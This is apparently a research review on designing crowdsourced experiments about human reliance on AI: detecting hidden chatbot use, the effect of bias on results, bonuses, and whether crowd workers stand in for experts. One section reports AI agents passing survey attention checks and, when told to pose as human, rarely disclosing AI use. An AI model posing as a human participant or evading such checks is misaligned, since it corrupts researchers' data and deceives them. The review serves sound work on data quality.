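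The researchers couldn't confirm any of their suspicions, because someone who writes answers in a word processor and pastes them in looks much like someone using a chatbot. Asking the workers didn't settle it either. None of the five suspects on Prolific admitted using AI, and neither did 22 of the 41 on Mechanical Turk, even though the researchers had told them in the survey that their answer wouldn't affect their pay.

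Chatbot use would be harder to detect with multi-hop questions, because a worker can read a short answer such as "Malfunkshun" on a phone and type it in a few seconds. Xu and Malkin's argument that nobody would bother to retype a chatbot's answer is reasonable for longer answers, such as a paragraph about drones. A single word also has no recognisable AI style. Copying the question would still leave a trace, unless the worker photographed the screen.

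### Participants that aren't people

AI agents can now operate a browser and complete a survey without a person. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) ran agents based on three small, freely available models through a test survey 600 times. All three models passed the attention checks on both question pages every time, so passing such a check is no longer evidence that a human answered.

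Estimates of how many AI agents take part in real studies vary widely. Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents through ten platforms and detected agents in 11–16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and 1% or fewer elsewhere. The detected responses looked more like the work of older scripted bots than of AI agents. Chen, Urminsky and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found that between 6% and 41% of online participants failed their AI tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some of the online failures may have been careless people or people using a chatbot, which would explain part of the disagreement.

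Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded Gordon and colleagues' study, employs two of its authors and built the detector it used. In testing, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Outside researchers can't check this because Prolific hasn't given them access to the tool.

The low estimate may not hold for long, even if it was right in early 2026. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, had nine agents take a survey that had paid people £0.75. Running costs, excluding hardware, ranged from just electricity to $1.81 per survey, and eight of the nine agents cost less than the payment. No single check caught all nine. The agents' written answers differed most clearly from people's, so a multi-hop experiment could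 ask workers to explain in a sentence or two how they found an answer.

In February 2026, Xu and Malkin asked three commercial agents to fill in the drone survey. Google's Gemini agent always refused. Anthropic's Claude and Perplexity's agent together completed the ordinary version in 38 of 60 attempts, but only seven of 60 when the survey asked participants not to use AI. These two agents also usually disclosed that they were AI. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues told their agents to pose as human, and only one of the nine regularly disclosed that it had used AI. A request not to use AI is therefore worth including, but it won't stop someone who sets up an agent to deceive.

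### What hidden help does to the results

Suppose workers get 70% of questions right alone and 82% with the AI, a true benefit of 12 points. If a share $c$ of the unaided group secretly uses an equally good AI, those workers also score 82%, and the measured benefit is

$$82 - \big[(1-c)\times 70 + c\times 82\big] = (1-c)\times 12$$

With $c = 0.25$, the 12-point difference shrinks to nine points. At the rate Xu and Malkin suspected in their first Prolific survey, it would shrink to 11, and at the Mechanical Turk rate, to two. Detecting a smaller difference takes more workers. The number needed is proportional to $1/(1-c)^2$, so with $c = 0.25$, an experiment that needed 207 workers per group would need about 370.

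A worker's own chatbot is unlikely to be exactly as good as the AI in the experiment. Let $u$ be the true unaided score, $A$ the score with the experiment's AI, and $s$ the score of workers who use their own. Then the measured benefit is

$$(A-u) + c\,(u-s)$$

The table keeps the same example, with a quarter of the unaided group using a chatbot.

| Chatbot users' score | Unaided group's average | Measured benefit |
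|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 17 points |
| 70% | 70% | 12 points |
| 82% | 73% | 9 points |
| 98% | 77% | 5 points |

The bias exaggerates the benefit only if the chatbot makes people less accurate than they would be alone. This could happen if workers paste in a question without its paragraphs and a weak model guesses the answer. With current models, the last row is more realistic, especially when the experimenters have fixed their own AI's accuracy at 70% or 80%. If half the group used a chatbot like the one in that row, the experiment's AI would seem to lower people's accuracy by two points.

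Workers in the aided group can use a chatbot too. If the same share $c$ of both groups submits a chatbot's answers, those workers' scores cancel out when the groups are compared, and the measured benefit is again $(1-c)$ times the true one, however good the chatbot is. The reliance measures would still be wrong, because a worker who rejects a wrong answer from the experiment's model only because a better chatbot disagreed would look like a careful reader.

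Removing suspected chatbot users from the unaided group can correct only part of the error, because these workers may be worse at the task than the rest. Suppose a quarter of the group use a chatbot, and that they would have scored 58% alone while the rest score 74%, for an average of 70%. If everyone scores 82% with AI, the true benefit is 12 percentage points. Researchers would measure a benefit of six points if they kept everybody, and eight if they removed the chatbot users, because the remaining workers are better than average.

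Researchers disagree about what to do with suspect data. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed workers using language models. Of these 44, 25 had excluded such answers from at least some of their data, and 6 had included some without any special treatment. Publishing the results both with and without the suspect answers would be better.

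### Requests, promises and obstacles

The best evidence on deterrents comes from research on looking up facts. In *Measuring Political Knowledge and Not Search Proficiency in Online Surveys*, DeBell used "catch questions" in five studies. These are so hard that anyone who answers correctly has almost certainly looked up the answer. Strongly worded instructions reduced lookups by about two thirds. Also asking respondents to promise not to look up answers, and asking anyone who was caught to stop, halved the remaining lookups, to 3%. Munzert and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of an American panel looked anything up after making a similar promise, although the promise was not randomly assigned.

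Chatbot use seems harder to prevent. Veselovsky and colleagues randomly assigned 720 workers to nine combinations of requests and obstacles. Directly asking workers not to use chatbots and showing them the text as an image reduced estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%. But current chatbots can read images, so that obstacle is now weaker. The direct request also led workers to keep fewer of the important keywords in their summaries. Blocking copy and paste deprives researchers of one of their best ways to detect chatbot use.

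I think the best approach for a multi-hop experiment is to ask workers for a promise, record copying and pasting without blocking them, and ask about AI use at the end. Every group should get the same request, such as to use only the help on the page. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, warn that drawing attention to AI can make participants suspicious. If only the unaided group saw this request, it could create a difference between the groups.

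Catch questions would be easy to add, because MuSiQue already includes questions whose paragraphs lack a necessary fact. A worker who keeps answering these correctly may be getting help, though some people will know the fact or guess it. Testing a small group under supervision would show how often people answer correctly without help. Xu and Malkin also suggest screen recording as a last resort, but it invades workers' privacy and can't show what they do on a phone.

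### Carelessness

Workers who get no help can still spoil the results of an unaided condition by not trying. Gordon and colleagues found that differences in human data quality between types of platform were several times larger than the effects of agents or chatbot use.

Workers can pass an attention check and still skim everything else. In Xu and Malkin's study, a question testing whether workers had understood a paragraph was somewhat better at identifying those suspected of using AI. It was answered correctly by 67.4% of the suspects and 90.9% of the others. All the chatbots that Xu and Malkin tried got it right, so the suspects may have used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest. But filtering on this question would have removed only 15 of the 46 suspects, along with 14 other people.

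Approval ratings were even less useful to Xu and Malkin, since every worker they recruited on Mechanical Turk had a rating above 98%. Ratings can stay high because many researchers don't reject work they suspect. Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed chatbot use, 29.5% said they had taken no action against workers. Filtering out fast workers wouldn't have helped Xu and Malkin either. The workers they suspected took a median of about ten minutes on the same pages, compared with about six for the others, although the difference wasn't significant.

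Excluding careless workers can also bias the comparison if the rule removes more of them from one group than the other. Suppose 80% of each group are careful and score 85% with or without the AI. The other 20% are careless and score 40% alone, or 70% by accepting everything the AI suggests. The AI then raises the average score by six points, from 76% to 82%. A rule that removes anyone scoring below 50% would exclude the careless workers only from the unaided group. That group's average would rise to 85% while the aided group's stayed at 82%, so the AI would appear to lower scores by three points.

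Researchers can avoid this by running the checks before assigning workers to groups. If they exclude workers later, they should follow a rule set in advance and also report the results with those workers included. In this example, though, the whole six-point benefit comes from careless workers, so it would be wrong to conclude that the AI helps people who are trying.

### Pay and bonuses

Careful and careless workers alike respond to what the experiment pays for. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which crowd workers made decisions with an AI. Base pay appeared in 83 of the papers and bonuses in 52, while eight didn't mention payment. Most gave no reason for the amounts, though a few cited a minimum wage or a platform's recommendation. Only 12 discussed how payment might have affected the results.

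The evidence on those effects is mixed. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiment, people relied less on the AI's wrong answers when correct answers earned them more. Another experiment in the review found that the amount at stake did not affect people's trust in a model. Both can be true because someone can trust an AI as much as before and still check it more carefully when more is at stake.

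How workers earn a bonus may matter as much as its size. One study in the review paid $1, plus $5 to anyone whose accuracy exceeded 65%. If the AI in such a study were right on 70% of the questions, workers could earn the full bonus by accepting every answer, and researchers might then mistake a sensible response to the payment for blind trust. A bonus for each correct answer avoids this problem because workers earn more for every AI mistake they correct.

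Kaur and colleagues also consider paying a bonus for correct answers only when the AI is wrong. They decide against it for a study of trip planning because it would reward the behaviour the researchers want to observe. Participants would also do best to assume that the AI was always wrong, since accepting its answer could never earn the bonus.

DeBell points out that paying for correct answers may encourage people to look them up. With multi-hop questions, the extra temptation is probably small. Suppose a worker would get 80% right alone and 95% with a chatbot. If each correct answer earns a 20-cent bonus, using the chatbot adds three cents per question to the worker's expected bonus, while the reading it could replace takes about 32 cents' worth of time. But 20 cents is too little to pay for a full check of the AI's answer, which by the earlier calculation takes about $1.08 worth of time.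 A $1.08 bonus would raise the expected gain from using the chatbot to about 16 cents per question, so a researcher who pays enough to encourage checking also needs better safeguards against outside help.

Kaur and colleagues propose five steps for making such choices deliberately: decide what the payment is meant to achieve, set the base pay, design any bonus, ask participants what they thought of the payment, and consider how it affected the results. They also provide a template for reporting the details. They have applied the steps only hypothetically, to two published studies, so there is no evidence yet that following them produces better data.

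## Whether crowd workers can stand in for experts

Mozannar and colleagues taught Mechanical Turk workers when to defer to an AI, but they write of "expert decision makers". In their model, a domain expert is someone whose skill at the task stays fixed while they learn about the AI. That assumption may not fit the workers, who were probably new to multi-hop questions and may have got better at them during the lessons.

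Applying results like theirs to doctors or judges takes an argument along these lines:

1. Crowd workers in an experiment face the same kind of choice as experts at work.
2. Expertise changes how well people do a task, but not how they use advice.
3. Higher stakes, accountability and time pressure don't alter the pattern.
4. So findings about how crowd workers rely on AI also hold for experts.

### How common the substitution is

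Of the 22 reliance experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed in April 2026, 20 used lay people or crowd workers. Half of the 22 papers list this as a limitation. In ten, the task was unrelated to the participants' knowledge.

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 studies of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced an AI's classification. At least 62% of the studies used lay people, and another 16% didn't describe their participants but probably used lay people too. Only six studies (9%) used subject experts. However, only eight used images that experts normally classify, such as medical scans. Most of the others used everyday images that anyone can recognise, so their lay participants weren't standing in for experts.

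Substituting crowd workers for experts matters more when the task belongs to a profession. In their earlier survey, Lai and colleagues found that most studies used tasks from fields such as justice, medicine and finance, but seldom recruited experts. Predicting whether a defendant will reoffend was an especially popular task, partly because the data were easy to get. Lai and colleagues say that it is unclear whether results from crowd workers would hold for judges or doctors, and that researchers often don't discuss how far their results generalise.

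### Whether the choice is the same

Changing the task can reverse a result even when the participants come from the same pool. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, using photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain share of each meal's nutrients, and was right 75% of the time. It explained its judgements with either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

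In one experiment, 183 Mechanical Turk workers predicted what the AI would decide, a proxy task that researchers use in place of the task they care about. In a separate experiment, 102 workers made their own judgments about the meals, most of them with the AI's advice. The table compares the two kinds of explanation.

| | Predicting the AI's decision | Judging the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation most workers trusted more | Photographs (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
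| Explanation most workers preferred | Photographs (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Workers' accuracy when the AI went wrong | Photographs 40%, ingredients 41% | Photographs 63%, ingredients 48% |

Workers who judged the meals trusted the ingredient lists more than the photographs, but did much better with the photographs when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people who have to predict an AI's decision must study its explanation, while people judging a meal can skip it. They repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

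Workers who judged the meals without the AI got only 46% of these yes/no questions right, which is no better than guessing. A dietitian would have had more reason to overrule the AI, so the experiment shows that the task matters but not what experts would do.

Müller found a similar reversal across the saliency-map studies. Highlighting usually helped people answer questions about the AI, such as what it would predict, only when the AI was wrong, but usually helped them classify the image only when it was right. More than half of the studies used only tasks about the AI, so the effect on a radiologist making a diagnosis could be the opposite of what they found.

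Recruiting experts doesn't solve the problem if the task is still too simple. Jesus and colleagues asked three professional fraud analysts to review online purchases, half of them fraudulent. The analysts could only approve or decline each purchase, and all mistakes counted equally. In this setup, explanations of an AI's risk score appeared to make the analysts more accurate.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, ran a more realistic version with the same three analysts. Only 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, as in the analysts' normal work. The analysts could also pass a purchase to a senior colleague, and the main measure was lost revenue. Each condition had 500 purchases. The explanations listed the six details that most influenced the risk score.

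| What analysts saw | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79 seconds |
| Details and risk score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51 seconds |
| Details, score and explanation (three methods) | 9.7–11.6% | 80.9–83.2% | 58–67 seconds |
| Details, score and randomly chosen details as an "explanation" | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56 seconds |
| Details, score and irrelevant "explanation" | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62 seconds |

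None of the real explanations significantly changed lost revenue or accuracy compared with the score alone. Two of the three methods slowed the analysts down by about 15 seconds per purchase. Yet the analysts felt more confident in their decisions with real explanations than with only the score. The score seems to have saved them nearly half a minute, though some of that may be due to practice, because the purchases without a score always came first.

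Lost revenue gives a very different picture from accuracy. Let $F$ be the value of the fraudulent purchases an analyst approves, $B$ the value of the legitimate ones they block, and $G$ the value of all the legitimate ones. With the weights that Amarasinghe and colleagues chose,

$$\text{share of revenue lost} = \frac{3F + 0.8B}{4G}$$

Approving a fraudulent purchase costs three times its price, partly because it attracts more fraud. Blocking an honest customer costs 0.8 times the price, since some will pay another way and most will come back. The 4 in the denominator is the sale itself plus three times its value in future business.

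An employee who approved everything without looking would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. But if every purchase cost the same, that employee would lose $(3 \times 0.15)/(4 \times 0.85)$, or about 13% of revenue, which is more than the analysts lost in any condition.

The same people took part in both experiments, so expertise can't explain the different result. The new measure can't fully explain it either, because the explanations didn't improve plain accuracy in the second experiment. The lower fraud rate or the option of asking a colleague may have mattered, or the original improvement may have been luck. Experiments with multi-hop questions usually resemble the simpler version, since workers can't pass a question to someone better informed and every question counts the same.

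Experts also have to notice what needs a decision. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) asked 18 clinicians from nine American institutions to label the medical terms in patients' notes. The clinicians had to find each term and match it to one of more than 400,000 labels. The work took each of them about eight hours. The notes are full of ambiguous shorthand such as "dc", which can mean stopping a drug, discharging a patient or a Doctor of Chiropractic.

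When the software suggested ten labels for a term they had selected, the clinicians usually noticed if none was good enough and searched for a better one. They were more easily misled when they expected the right label to be on the list and it wasn't. In another condition, the software had already marked and labelled some of the terms. The clinicians corrected wrong labels, but they were slightly less willing to correct badly marked terms and showed less initiative in marking others. In exit surveys, they said they had been thorough.

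A multi-hop experiment can't reveal this kind of omission because its questions are written in advance. Levy and colleagues had no lay group to compare with the clinicians, and lay people could hardly have done the task.

### Whether experts use advice differently

The best evidence that expertise affects people's performance more than their use of advice comes from a study of chest X-ray diagnosis. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine, who see chest X-rays often but have less training in reading them. Each doctor diagnosed eight cases with written advice that was right for six and wrong for two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI.

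The first two rows of the table are calculated from the paper's other figures.

| | Radiologists | Other doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with right advice | about 90% | about 75% |
| Accuracy with wrong advice | about 50% | about 38% |
| Misdiagnosed both cases with wrong advice | 28% | 42% |
| Correctly diagnosed both cases with wrong advice | 28% | 17% |

Radiologists were more accurate throughout, but the gap in accuracy between cases with right and wrong advice was almost the same for both groups, at 40 and 38 percentage points. Radiologists were also better at recognizing wrong advice, which they rated one point below right advice, while the other doctors rated it only 0.4 points lower. Radiologists also gave advice lower ratings when they thought it came from an AI, but the label made no significant difference to their diagnoses.

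Similar gaps don't prove that the two groups used the advice in the same way, because nobody diagnosed the cases without it. If radiologists would have got 80% right alone, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 30 points and right advice raised it by only ten. If the other doctors would have got 50% right alone, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 12 points and right advice raised it by 25. In that case, the advice would have mostly hurt the radiologists while mostly helping the other doctors. Even the less expert group were doctors, who have far more relevant knowledge than most crowd workers.

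In a follow-up, radiologists and non-radiologists seemed to respond differently. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, gave 222 doctors only correct advice. Marks showing where the problem was, included on some of the X-rays, improved non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.7% (p = 0.042) and radiologists' by 3.4% (p = 0.12).

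The experiment doesn't show that the marks helped one group more than the other, even though only the first result is statistically significant. The p-values imply standard errors of about 2.8 and 2.2 points, so the 2.3-point difference between the two improvements has a standard error of about 3.5 and could easily be chance. Radiologists in this experiment also rated advice about equally whether it supposedly came from an AI or a person, so their earlier dislike of AI advice may not be a stable trait of experts.

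Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found a clearer difference between experts and crowd workers. They compared 301 Mechanical Turk workers with 70 professionals in American national security, who made forecasts more often in their jobs. Everyone guessed a person's weight from a photograph and made three forecasts, such as whether Britain would formally start leaving the European Union before July 2017. They then received advice, supposedly from either an algorithm or other people, and could revise their answers. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

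$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

A person who ignores the advice scores 0 and one who adopts it completely scores 1. The advice on Britain was 54%, so someone who first said 30% and moved to 36% would score 0.25.

The professionals gave advice about 0.6 standard deviations less weight than the workers did. Workers relied more on advice from an algorithm than on the same advice from people, but professionals largely disregarded both. With advice from an algorithm, the workers' forecasts were more accurate than the professionals'.

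That last result depends on only three events. One was whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016. The advice gave this a 20% chance, and Tesla delivered 76,230. If it had delivered 5% more, people who ignored the advice would have looked right. The evidence that these professionals resisted advice is therefore stronger than the evidence that resisting it was a mistake. Expertise may also not be the only reason the groups differed, since all but three of the professionals were men, compared with about half of the workers, and the professionals were older on average.

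The timing of the advice may partly explain why the forecasters resisted it while many doctors were wrong when the advice was wrong. The forecasters committed to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas the doctors saw it along with the X-ray. An experiment that varied the order for both experts and lay people could separate the effect of expertise from the effect of answering first.

Confidence may matter as much as skill. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied how people respond to an AI that sometimes gives no advice. In their experiment, 455 Prolific workers made eight personal finance decisions, such as which credit card to choose. They answered first, could switch after seeing the AI's advice, and never learned whether they or the AI was right. The AI abstained on two of the middle questions for one group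 and always gave advice to the other.

The researchers call the 115 workers who rated their own financial skills most highly "experts", though they didn't have to be professionals. The table shows how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two questions, when both groups got advice.

| | AI had always given advice | AI had sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Rated their own skills highly (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
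| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstaining seems to have made the self-rated experts more willing to take later advice. The drop among the others could be due to chance, but the two groups' responses differed significantly. The average effect, weighted by group size, was almost zero, so a researcher who looked only at the average would have concluded that abstaining makes no difference.

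The accuracy of people's first answers did not significantly affect their response to abstention. Wolczynski and colleagues conclude that the response depends on how competent people believe they are, not on how competent they are. This is plausible, but a handful of questions is a rough measure of financial skill, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect.

They also argue that abstaining works by sparing self-rated experts the effort of weighing every recommendation. These participants reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained, but by the researchers' own estimate, the reduced effort accounts for only about two of the 15 percentage points.

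Each question had two equally good options. On the last two questions, if a participant had already picked one of them, the AI recommended the other, so ignoring it did no harm. The 38.2% is therefore not evidence that self-rated experts were wrong to resist the AI.

If professionals resist advice mainly because they are confident, researchers could learn something about them by studying confident crowd workers. But a radiologist who overrules an AI also has knowledge to rely on, which a worker who only feels expert may lack. Levy and colleagues did not find that clinicians who were better at the task misplaced their trust less, but with only 18 participants, the correlation would have had to be close to 0.5 to reach significance.

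### Stakes, accountability and time

None of these comparisons varied the stakes, participants' accountability for their decisions, or the time they had. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze-solving study, higher pay for correct answers made participants rely less on wrong advice, but a bonus is very different from responsibility for a patient.

Crowd workers' answers in a study don't have serious consequences just because the subject is serious. No defendant goes to prison because a crowd worker predicts that they will reoffend. The same limit applies to experts in online studies. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that a web-based tool can't fully reproduce the risk of a real diagnosis, so their radiologists were also, in a sense, proxies for radiologists at work.

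Checking should be more worthwhile when the stakes are higher, and the stakes can vary a lot within one job. Under the fraud study's weights, approving a purchase with a 15% chance of being fraudulent has an expected cost of $9 if the purchase is for $20 and $225 if it is for $500. A sensible analyst would spend longer on the $500 purchase, but a crowd worker who earns the same bonus for every correct answer has no such reason to.

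Time pressure could make crowd workers rely too much on AI and experts too little. Wolczynski and colleagues describe a field study of radiologists in three departments that had AI tools. In two of the departments, the radiologists stopped considering the AI's findings because weighing them up was so demanding. A crowd worker in a hurry saves time by accepting the AI's answer, but a radiologist who is going to examine the scan anyway may save time by ignoring it.

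Having to justify a decision could also lead doctors to check the AI more carefully, or to follow it because a mistake is easier to defend if the AI made it too.

Experts also get different feedback at work. The fraud analysts said in interviews that they normally learn from continual feedback, which the experiment didn't provide. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people learned through feedback to distrust a bad adviser, so the analysts might get better at using explanations over months of work. Doctors often never find out whether a diagnosis was right, so they might not improve in the same way.

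### What lay participants are good for

Lay people are the real users of many AI tools. Goyal and colleagues point to chatbots and search engines as examples, and in research on those tools, professors would be standing in for lay people.

Recruiting lay people also makes it affordable to run an experiment that isolates a cause. With the group size, time and pay given earlier, an experiment that could detect a five-point rise in accuracy would cost about $1,300 before platform fees. The fraud study used all three available analysts, too few to assign to different conditions, so the effect of the risk score is hard to separate from the effect of practice. Gaube and colleagues kept their first study to eight cases so that enough doctors would finish it. If the results of a small study of experts are mostly noise, a large study of lay people can be more informative, even about experts.

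Experts over-rely on AI as well. More than a quarter of the radiologists misdiagnosed both cases that came with wrong advice, and the clinicians in Levy and colleagues' study left some of the software's mistakes uncorrected. So when crowd workers accept wrong answers, researchers shouldn't attribute this entirely to ignorance or low effort. But the two groups may not over-rely equally often, and the same remedy may not work for both.

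### Which findings travel

People's opinions of an AI are a poor guide to how well they use it, and this is the finding most likely to hold for everyone. Mechanical Turk workers trusted the ingredient lists more but did better with the photographs. Radiologists rated advice lower when it was labeled as coming from an AI, but the label didn't significantly affect their diagnoses. Fraud analysts felt more confident with explanations that didn't improve their decisions. Because these studies differ in their tasks and participants, the pattern is unlikely to be peculiar to crowd workers.

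Crowd experiments can also disprove general claims. If explanations make lay people accept more wrong answers, then explanations do not always protect against over-reliance, and a hospital has reason to test them before using them.

What crowd workers show about a mechanism also applies to experts when the mechanism doesn't depend on what the participants know. People can't check a claim against evidence they don't have, whether they are crowd workers missing a Wikipedia paragraph or doctors missing a test result. But how much the evidence helps does depend on what they know, because experts already know more of the relevant facts and have less need to read them. The size of the effect in Goyal and colleagues' experiment therefore can't be used as an estimate for doctors.

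Researchers need to study experts to measure how often they over-rely on a tool, and to learn whether over-reliance or under-reliance is the bigger problem in a profession. A warning that makes crowd workers more sceptical could do harm among forecasters who already ignore good advice. To judge whether a tool is worth using in a particular job, researchers also need to test it on the real task, with its usual error rate, the help normally available and the consequences of each kind of mistake.

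Researchers can reasonably try many designs on crowd workers and then test the best ones on experts. This saves money, but it can discard designs that would help only experts. An AI that sometimes abstains would probably have failed such a trial, because its average effect on Wolczynski and colleagues' participants was close to zero. Researchers who take this approach should therefore at least look separately at the crowd workers who know the subject well and those who think they do.
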